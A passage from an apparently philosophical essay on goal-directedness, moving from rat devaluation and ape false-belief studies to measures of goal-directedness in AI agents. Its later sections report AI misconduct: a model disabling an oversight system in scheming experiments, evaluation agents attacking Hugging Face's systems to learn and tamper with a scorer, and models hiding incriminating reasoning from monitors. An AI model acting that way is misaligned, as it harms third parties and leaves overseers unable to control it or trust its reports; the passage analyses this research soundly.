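2. With no lever available, the experimenters gave the rats pellets to eat and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some rats the nausea followed the food they had worked for, and for others it followed the free food.
3. The experimenters put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

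In the third stage, the rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food.

Presses no longer produced pellets, so the rats could not have stopped because each press brought something disgusting, which would be ordinary punishment. All the rats had been sick, and all had eaten both foods, so general misery or a dislike of the box can't explain the difference between the groups. The nausea never followed a press either. If food had only stamped in the habit of pressing, as Thorndike supposed, both groups should have pressed equally. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced, and later combined this with what they had learned about the food.

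A behaviourist can still explain the result by the rats' history, as long as it includes the nausea. But the purpose of the pressing shows which parts of that history matter. If a rat presses to get sugar pellets, anything that makes the pellets less attractive should reduce its pressing. Nausea and a large meal of the pellets should both do this, though they have little else in common. The result therefore favours a teleological description, and it also suggests that something in the rat connects the lever with a particular food.

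### Presses that no longer depend on the food

In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Some rats earned 100 pellets before nausea put them off the food, and others earned 500. The first group then pressed less. The second group refused to eat the pellets but still pressed about as much as rats that liked them.

For these rats, the history of reinforcement gives the better description. Before the nausea, "It presses to get food" would have fitted them as well as it fitted the other rats, and their longer record of hard work might even have suggested that they wanted the food more. This is a problem for Rachlin's advice to read purposes from long patterns of behaviour, because an animal that has followed the same routine for a year may no longer be acting for the end that established it. He could include the test in the pattern, but without it he would have misjudged the rats.

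Whether pressing becomes habitual depends on how the food is earned as well as on the amount of training. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats trained on ratio schedules but not in rats trained on interval schedules, where pressing faster soon stops earning more food. Dickinson suggested that rats keep acting for a goal as long as they experience changes in how much they press together with changes in what it earns. After long training they press at a steady rate and no longer experience such changes. The relation between pressing and food over many minutes, which Baum emphasised, may therefore determine whether a press has a purpose as well as how fast the rat presses. In 2010 Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats trained with two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation after the same long training that had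 made a single action habitual.

Brain damage can disrupt habits while leaving goal-directed control intact. In 2004 Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine damaged the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, in some rats before training them for a long time. These rats still pressed the lever less when the food lost its value, but undamaged rats with the same training did not. "Habit" and "goal-directed action" therefore seem to have different inner causes. A purely behavioural account can describe what both groups of rats do, but it doesn't explain why damage to one part of the brain should keep rats sensitive to the food's value after long training.

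### Chicks that chased their dinner

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990) that an animal's act is intentional if it depends on a belief that the act will bring about some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. An experimenter can test for the desire by changing the outcome's value, as in devaluation, and for the belief by changing whether the act brings about the outcome.

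They needed both tests because behaviour that looks purposeful can still fail. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a bowl of food that moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it, and came towards them twice as fast as they ran away. A chick had to run away from the food to eat, but the chicks mostly kept chasing it. On an ordinary farm, a chick running to its food is a clear example of purpose. It steers by the gap between itself and the bowl, which Rosenblueth and colleagues would have called teleological. But its running does not depend on whether running gets it the food, so it fails the test for belief.

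Rats can pass a similar test. In 1980 Lynn Hammond trained rats to press a lever for water, then gave them water just as often when they were not pressing. Pressing still produced water, but it no longer made water more likely, and the rats pressed much less. This drop is not easily explained by the theory that reinforcement strengthens whatever act precedes it, because reinforcement still followed some presses. A rat sensitive to whether pressing makes a difference would be expected to press less.

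The desire criterion is harder to apply. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson made rats sick after the rats had pressed a lever for food. A single illness made the rats ready to reject the food, but they kept pressing for it until they had tasted it again. If "desire" named one disposition, the eating and the pressing should have changed together. A separately stored value seems to control the pressing, and the rat updates that value by experience. People may similarly order a drink that once made them ill and notice only at the first sip that they can't bear it.

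Heyes and Dickinson require more of an animal than Dennett does, because its act must depend on a belief and a desire that are separate from each other. To pass both tests, an animal must have learned a relation between an act and an outcome that remains available when the outcome's value changes. It does not need a language or a sentence in its head. The rats with moderate training seem to meet this condition, and for them "it presses because it wants the food and believes that pressing produces it" has a clear, testable meaning.

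### Habits in people

People have habits, but experimenters have found it surprisingly hard to produce them as Adams did in rats. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty trained volunteers to press buttons for snacks, some for one day and some for three. The volunteers then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days did not.

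In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues found no overall effect of the amount of training in a study whose plan four laboratories had registered in advance. An unplanned analysis suggested that people who felt less stressed became more habitual with practice, while people who felt more stressed were habitual from the start. Because that comparison was unplanned, it needs its own replication.

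A test that allows time to think may also miss a habit. In a 2019 study, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing a particular key for each symbol over several days, then swapped the keys for some of the symbols. When participants had time to think, they pressed the new keys correctly. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, they often pressed the old ones. They had both the habit and the goal, and the time they had to prepare a response determined which one controlled it.

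Continuing to press for an unwanted snack is also weaker evidence of habit in a person than in a rat, because a volunteer may think that the experimenter wants her to go on, or that she will be hungry again by the evening. The human experiments therefore give little support to the idea that repetition alone replaces goals with habits. The logic of devaluation still holds, since someone who stops working when a reward loses its value shows that the work depended on that value.

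### A search in the wrong place

Devaluation can show that an animal acts for a goal, but not whether it attributes beliefs to others it watches. To test that, experimenters need a case like the woman walking round the missing pond, where predicting from her goal and the real situation gives the wrong answer.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the best-known test in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. When experimenters ask where Maxi will look, children under about four usually choose the cupboard where the chocolate now is. The teleological stance predicts this, since going there would be the efficient way to get the chocolate. Older children choose the cupboard where he left it, and it is hard to describe their answer without saying that they know what he believes.

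Experiments that asked children no questions then suggested that much younger children could pass. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person reached for a toy's real hiding place after the toy had moved without her knowledge. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Csibra found that most two-year-olds in a small group looked in advance at the place where a mistaken woman should search. Zawidzki argues that such results show only an enhanced teleological stance, not that infants ascribe states with the main properties of beliefs. For example, an infant might take account of which objects a person has come across without understanding that she could misrepresent the same object in many other ways.

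For *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orang-utans and recorded where they looked. In one film, a man watches a figure in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. After the man goes indoors, the figure moves to the other haystack and then runs away. The man comes back with a stick to hit the haystack where he thinks the figure is. In a second film, the figure steals an object and hides it in one of two boxes. Of the apes that looked at either hiding place as the man approached, most looked first at the one where he falsely believed his target was.

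The figure or object had gone by then, so the apes could not have been looking at its real location. An observer who relied only on the real situation would have had no reason to prefer either place. The result favours a description in terms of belief over the plain teleological stance.

An ape could still look in the right place in both films by following a learned rule about behaviour, such as "people search where they last saw a thing". Even "saw" need not refer to a mental state, because the rule could be about which way the man was facing when the thing was last there. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in 2003 that such rules could explain the results of many supposed tests of mind-reading in chimpanzees equally well, and Perner and Ted Ruffman made the same argument about infants in 2005. In their interpretation, the ape would be relating one piece of behaviour to another, as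 a behaviourist does.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned close up that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it. All of them then watched a film in which the man went behind a similar barrier while somebody moved the object he wanted. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look where the man had last seen the object. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule based only on the man's position and movements would have led them to expect the same thing.

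The apes must therefore have used their own experience of seeing, or failing to see, to predict what he would do. A critic can extend the rule once more, to "people search where a thing was when nothing that blocks my view was blocking theirs", but this comes close to crediting the man with seeing. It still leaves out belief as a state that could also come from a lie or a bad inference, and that would guide whatever else he did. The argument about counting links gives a reason to include such a state if apes can handle many causes and many effects, but these films tested only a few. In a 2008 study by Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, chimpanzees competing for food took account of what a rival knew but not of what it falsely believed. The ape experiments are thus stronger evidence that apes are sensitive to what others have seen than that they fully understand belief.

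The evidence on infants has become less secure. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues reported that they had largely failed to replicate several tests of whether people look in advance at where someone will search. In 2021 Dora Kampis and colleagues, including Southgate and Csibra, reported that they had repeated the 2007 experiment with two-year-olds in two laboratories and had not reproduced its result. Many of the children did not look ahead reliably even when the woman knew where the object was, so the method may have failed to measure their expectations.

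ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that pool their results for much larger samples, has tested another well-known finding about infants and goals. Earlier experiments had found that babies preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2024, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported results from 567 babies in 37 laboratories. About 49 per cent of those who saw the climber chose the helper, which is what guessing would produce. The result shows how unreliable a striking finding from a few dozen infants can be, and most of the experiments with circles and lamps were no larger. It doesn't refute the teleological stance, because babies could recognise the climber's goal without caring who helped it.

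The network began its work on beliefs with a simpler question than whether toddlers understand false beliefs. It planned to test several hundred toddlers on whether they expect a pursuer to head for its quarry's hiding place more often when the pursuer has seen the quarry go there than when it has not. A difference would mean that toddlers take account of what the pursuer has seen, which the plain teleological stance does not allow for. They could do so without expecting anyone to search confidently in the wrong place.

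## Describing goal-directed behaviour in artificial agents

A computer-controlled agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. It takes five steps to the right and arrives at a blue square. The claim that it was heading for the square is a model of its movements, and we can compare this model with others by calculating how probable the five steps are under each.

Suppose an agent heading for the square steps towards it with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes one of the other three directions. An agent that moves at random steps right with probability 0.25. The five steps have a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, under the goal model and 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, under the random one. The exact ratio is 3.2⁵, so the steps are about 336 times as probable under the goal model.

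But a rule such as "go right with probability 0.8" fits these steps as well as the goal does, and another hundred steps to the right would not separate the two, whereas moving the square would. Suppose we put it five steps to the left, and the agent goes left five times. The goal model still gives each step a probability of 0.8, while the rule gives each one only 0.2/3, or 0.067. The odds are then 12⁵, or nearly 250,000 to 1, in favour of the goal. If the agent goes right five times instead, the odds are equally heavy against the goal. Outcome devaluation follows the same logic, since the experimenter changes what the food is worth to the rat instead of recording more presses.

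### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built on Dennett's intentional stance to develop a general method for comparing two descriptions of a system's behaviour. They describe a "device" by listing which output follows each input, and an "agent" by a goal, working out its outputs from what would achieve that goal. They give both descriptions equal prior probability, then use Bayes' rule to calculate which one a record of behaviour supports.

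They tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. A device could respond to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which made 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible sets of responses. An agent could have one of only four goals, one for each balloon, and could make mistakes. The researchers chose the paths themselves. Their scores imply these odds:

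| Path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect path to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple set of reactions was unlikely to lead there. The odds therefore measure how confident we can be that the triangle has a goal, not how well it pursues that goal.

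On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward the green one. Describing the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal explained this path much worse than describing it as a device, but describing it as an agent that could occasionally change its goal explained the path much better. Each change of goal lowers the probability of the path under the agent description, so one can't make that description fit by inventing a new goal for every step. This kind of penalty is a good answer to Chomsky's complaint about Skinner's stimuli when the same complaint is made about goals.

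The method can favour an agent description even when nothing inside the system looks ahead. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, picks a move by reacting to the current position. A full description of how it reacts would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts its moves well. By the same standard, Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list, would count as an agent.

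### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) defined agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. They criticised methods that consider only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to, and it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They also pointed out that when a system makes only a single choice between two actions, describing it by its goals can't be shorter than naming the action.

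Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. An experimenter can now change one of two things and give the mouse time to learn about it. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that is after cheese should start going left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, it should also go left, in order to slide right. The chicks that kept running after a retreating bowl of food failed a test very like this one.

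A thermostat also fails this test, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, though the thermostat alone isn't. They treat programs that learn by reinforcement in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour, but the program usually can't adapt once its settings are frozen after training.

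This resembles Wright's analysis of purpose, in which an act has a goal if its tendency to achieve the goal is what brought it about. In a frozen program, that tendency shaped the behaviour during training. Language models blur the distinction, because their weights are normally frozen in use but they can still respond to new information. If a model reads that two commands have swapped their effects, it may well swap the commands it gives. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the model is then an agent with respect to changes it can learn about from text, though perhaps not with respect to others.

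### How much a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score for how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. Their mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The model that fits it best also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. On average, the natural logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's choice is

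0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

For a model that guesses at random, it is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. Each choice therefore typically multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by about 1.2, and the odds reach 1,000 to 1 after about 36 choices. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and the odds reach 1,000 to 1 after ten choices. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably.

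MacDermott and colleagues score how goal-directed an agent's behaviour is, and the score depends on how easily the agent could have succeeded by accident. They tested their method in a simulated world where an agent must cross from one corner to another without going over a cliff, while gusts of wind blow it towards the edge. When they enlarged the target area, the best possible agent scored lower, because more ways of moving would have ended there anyway. When they instead had a computer search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent had gone to the nearest part of the target, as if it wanted only those squares. An observer might therefore credit the agent with a narrower goal than the one its reward specified.

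They also proved that if an agent's choices can affect next week only through tomorrow, it will look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. Similarly, Rachlin's man with the hammer would score at least as high for finishing the floor as for sheltering his family, if his hammering affected their shelter only through the floor. The score alone can't show which purpose is wider, but offering the family a finished house might.

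Anyone using the method must also decide which outcomes could be goals. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of performing those actions, so measuring how strongly a language model is directed towards producing the text it produces would be pointless. MacDermott and colleagues add that their score describes behaviour only in the conditions they measured. A goal may predict behaviour well there and badly elsewhere, as "go right" predicts well before the square moves and badly afterwards.

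### Measuring blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that measures of success confuse pursuing a goal with being able to reach it. A weak player can try as hard as a champion. They defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal, and calculated it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

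Researchers gave language models tasks with up to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically out by about 10 per cent, and the researchers told it that repeated readings would help. For an 8-centimetre block, one reading is typically out by 0.8 centimetres, but the average of 16 readings by only 0.2. In a separate test, the model only had to report the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate how well it would choose blocks for the tower if it measured them just as carefully.

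Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to build an 18-centimetre tower but builds one of 17 centimetres, its score is two thirds. A model that measures badly can still get the full score by doing as well as its measurements allow.

In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible, or build the towers while random errors disrupted their moves and Wikipedia passages interrupted them. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they too seemed to fall a little short on measuring tasks, though the shortfall was within the margin of error.

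All eight models took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each of five blocks, wrote that it should probably take more, and continued without doing so. Three of its readings were over 10 centimetres, so at least those three were wrong. The researchers found that a decline in performance over longer conversations did not explain the drop.

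The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its full ability.

The design is good because it separates two explanations of a bad tower, but it only measures whether models pursue the goal in their instructions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring may be pursuing another goal. A behaviourist could explain this without mentioning goals, by saying that training had reinforced brevity. One could test this by training a model without penalising length and seeing whether it then takes more readings. All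 eight models are also old now, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering because these tended to invent the results of their own actions.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the test of moving the square. It combines controlled changes to an agent's surroundings, tasks with several goals, and a search of the agent's internal activity for representations that might guide its behaviour. The combination is useful because a model may represent the square's location without using that information, or reach the square without representing its location.

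*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither observing a system nor probing its inner states can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical faults in the definition that MacDermott and colleagues use, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many interacting agents. An observer does have to choose the possible goals and what to compare them with, but a measurement can depend on a choice like this and still be objective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither speed is a matter of opinion. The mouse's score of 0.19 is objective in the same sense. The choice is harder for a system with no obvious list of goals, such as a language model that can attempt almost any task.

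### Whether language models believe and want things

Interpretationist philosophers think that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that those beliefs and desires would best explain. In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defended ascribing these states to language models on these grounds. Doing so appeals to people who use the models because it helps them predict what a model will do. If we suppose that a model booking a trip believes a report that the airport is closed and wants the trip to succeed, we can predict from this alone that it will look for trains, move the hotel booking and warn the traveller.

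In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look for beliefs and desires in a system's mechanisms as well as its behaviour. People explain one another mainly by such attitudes, and he expects them to be central to explaining AI too. He proposes "thought logging", which would keep a running record of everything relevant that a system believes, wants or considers probable. An existing method, probing, trains a small program to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. If the log recorded that the model believed the airport was closed, researchers could alter the corresponding activity and see whether the behaviours that this belief would explain all changed. If they did, that would be better evidence that something in the model works like a belief than a probe alone, which shows only that the information is present.

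In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give a more cautious account. They argue that a dialogue system plays the character described in its opening instructions and adjusts the part as the conversation goes on. It draws on the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training data. In a conversation that resembles a love triangle, it may start to play the rejected lover. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, notes that this role-play framing lets us use human terms with some impunity, just as we can say that Othello is jealous without thinking that the actor is.

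*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) provides some early evidence for this account. Its researchers estimated which training texts had most affected particular answers. When an early assistant talked like a hostile superintelligence, the most influential texts were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. This is the sort of history that Skinner wanted, and it supports the idea that the model was imitating how such characters behave. But the researchers note that many different mechanisms could produce role-play, so the description doesn't identify the one inside the model.

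Unlike an actor who plays a thief and gives the purse back after the show, a model that plays a thief while it has access to someone's bank account may really move the money. Predicting what the model will do depends mainly on knowing what would make it stop. If it is playing a part, changing the script should change its behaviour even when the opportunities and rewards stay the same. If it has a more stable goal, the behaviour should continue when the script changes and stop when it no longer serves that goal.

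### The lesson of the apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) fear that research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, is repeating the mistakes of psychologists who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. A gorilla called Koko learned over 1,000 signs. By 1978, many researchers thought they were close to talking with other species.

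The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for this too, and had named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, but it repeated only five different ones to ask for an orange. Nim seemed to have learned that making a lot of signs would bring food sooner. Terrace's results ended most of the funding.

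Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute blame the errors of early ape-language research on excitement about an astonishing claim, researchers' desire for it to be true, reliance on anecdotes without control conditions, and the lack of a theory of what would count as language. They see similar faults in studies of scheming, and ask researchers to avoid mentalistic language that their evidence doesn't justify. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. The model then learned that its developers had a different goal, and sometimes disabled an oversight system. We could say that it schemed to protect its goal, or that it followed a forceful instruction. Repeating the test without the forceful wording would help to distinguish these explanations, as Terrace's recordings of a chimpanzee helped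 to distinguish sentences from begging.

Researchers on scheming have some good replies. They can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence between runs, which nobody could do with Nim. The criticism applies to many published experiments, but the field can correct these faults more easily than primatologists could. A single case also matters more for safety than for linguistics, because one real break-in is enough to show that a system can do harm, whether or not anyone calls it scheming, while one "water bird" is poor evidence of grammar.

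Leaving out mental words is not always safer, either. If we replace "the model lied" with "the model produced a false statement", we lose the difference between a lie and a mistake. We can describe that difference in terms of behaviour, since we would expect a mistake to appear whoever is reading, and a lie to depend on what the reader would do if told the truth. A researcher who has tested this can reasonably summarise the results with the word "lied". Summerfield and colleagues could accept this, since they object to unwarranted claims and say that they take the risks seriously.

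### Ascribing a motive

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on computer-security tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) instead thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the tasks were scored.

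The investigators drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. In a short summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not question the main model involved.

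The agents' behaviour supports this account at least as well as the reasons they gave. Many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they also had a way to produce the answers the scorer would require. If they had been seeking answers, they should have lost interest at that point, but they kept trying to find out about the scoring.

We can describe this without mentioning motives. The agents had tasks they could not complete as set. Having more of the right answers did not reduce their activity, which was still directed at information about the scorer. Training had presumably reinforced whatever raised their scores. This functional description suggests practical measures, such as removing impossible tasks and checking what training rewards. But the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, which is the history a behaviourist would most want.

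The functional version also has trouble with a mistake the agents made. They had read a paper about the test and taken it to mean that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had not set up such a check, and that the answers the agents already had would have passed. Much of the agents' effort therefore went into getting past a check that did not exist. A behaviourist can say that the behaviour depended on the paper, but must also say how the agents interpreted it. "They believed that the scorer would check" is shorter, and it lets us predict that telling them the truth would have made much of their research into the scorer pointless.

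None of this implies that the agents felt frustrated or hopeful. According to The Decoder, even METR put the word "motives" in quotation marks when it called for investigations of such incidents.

### What a model writes before it acts

Many language models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer or act. Researchers often treat it as a record of the model's thinking, but it can leave out things that influenced the answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers slipped a hint about the right answer into a question. The hint often changed the model's answer, but this influence appeared in the written reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. People can also fail to report what influenced them, as Greenspoon's students did when his murmurs changed their speech.

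Written reasoning is therefore more behaviour to explain, but it can also be part of the explanation. Each word a model writes becomes part of the text from which it produces the next one. In this respect, its reasoning is more like the figures an accountant writes down to work out a total than a report made afterwards. Experimenters can delete or replace a sentence in the reasoning and see whether the action changes. If removing "the scorer will check this" makes a model stop tampering, the sentence contributed to the tampering. If nothing changes, the sentence may have had no effect on the action.

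How far to trust a model's reasoning also depends on what training has rewarded. Rachlin gave a similar warning about praising people for their good intentions. Summerfield and colleagues cite evidence that models seem to have learned to leave incriminating remarks out of their reasoning when developers monitored it to prevent cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, and its agents wrote quite openly about cheating. Those agents' stated reasons are better evidence than they would be if training had rewarded them for sounding innocent.

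### Planning in a simulator

Some systems choose what to do by simulating it first. Gan (2025), in *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence*, describes a robot that uses simulation to recognise chairs. It builds a three-dimensional model of an object from camera images, then simulates dropping the object to find out which way up it will stand. Next, it simulates dropping a human figure onto the object. If the figure ever comes to rest in a sitting position, as judged by its height, joint angles and points of contact with the object, the robot classifies the object as a chair.

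After training on 30 examples, the system was right about 97 per cent of 300 test objects in random orientations. Systems that judged by appearance did worse, and one of them had needed nearly 10,000 examples. The comparison somewhat favours simulation because chairs are made for sitting. Simulating sitting would help less in recognising something without such a use, such as a cloud.

The chair robot relies on laws of physics that programmers gave it. Other systems learn their simulator from experience. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program to dodge fireballs in a video game by letting it practise entirely inside its own learned model of the game, and it could then play the real one. A planning system can use such a model before each move. Suppose a robot at a junction simulates both corridors, predicts a locked door on the left and turns right. Whether it has imagined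 the door depends on the definition:

| Definition of imagining | Does the robot imagine the door? |
|---|---|
| Having an inner picture | Yes, if the simulator generates something like an image, but perhaps not if it predicts only a few numbers such as "door: locked" |
| Seeing in the absence of the thing seen (Skinner) | Only if the robot can see at all, which the simulation doesn't show |
| Behaving as one would in the thing's presence (Rachlin) | Yes, because it turns right as it would if it had seen the door, and the simulator is just the mechanism |
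| Perceptual processing that the senses don't directly trigger (Nanay) | Yes, if the predictions go through the same processes as images from its camera |
| An active representation of the sensory details of something absent (Blaisdell) | Yes, if the prediction includes how the door would look |

By Rachlin's definition, a robot that always turned right would be imagining the door on this occasion just as much as the robot with the simulator. Rachlin would need a longer record of their behaviour to tell them apart. The first time someone unlocked the left-hand door and told both robots, only the one with the simulator might change its route. The functional difference between them is therefore real and testable, although it comes from the process that Rachlin set aside. The chair robot is a clearer case than the junction for anyone who thinks that imagination plays a part in perception, because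 it recognises a chair by simulating what would happen if somebody sat there. The simulated sitter is not in any camera image. But the physics program isn't a visual process, so on Nanay's definition the robot probably has no imagery.

Ha and Schmidhuber's program also resembled a person misled by imagination. In early attempts, it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. These movements were appropriate in its simulator but failed in the real game. Describing that failure requires mentioning what the simulator represented, but not what, if anything, the program experienced.

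### The model, the part it plays, or a single run

When we say that "the agent" wants something, we may mean the trained model, the character it is playing, or one run of the model with its own task and its own record of what has happened. We rarely have to choose between such meanings with people, but a single language model can play many characters, and thousands of runs can go on at once without sharing memories.

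The Hugging Face incident shows why it matters whether a goal is attributed to each run or to the group. About 1,200 runs took part in the messages, and Greenblatt attributes most of the attack to one internal OpenAI model and roughly 5 per cent of the activity to another. If each run had been trying only to pass its own task, none should have risked failing it, but some did so to gain information for the others. A shared goal predicts this better than 1,200 separate goals do, but the evidence is slightly weaker than it first appears, because some of these runs already thought they had been disqualified and had little to lose.

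A practical way to decide whether a tendency belongs to the model, the part it is playing or a single run is to find out what would have to change for the behaviour to change. If a model stops measuring blocks too soon in every task and under every set of instructions, the tendency belongs to the model, and the place to look for a cause is its training. If the tendency disappears when the opening instructions describe a different character, it belongs to the part. If it appears only in a run where the model has read a mistaken message, it belongs to that run and not to other runs of the same model.
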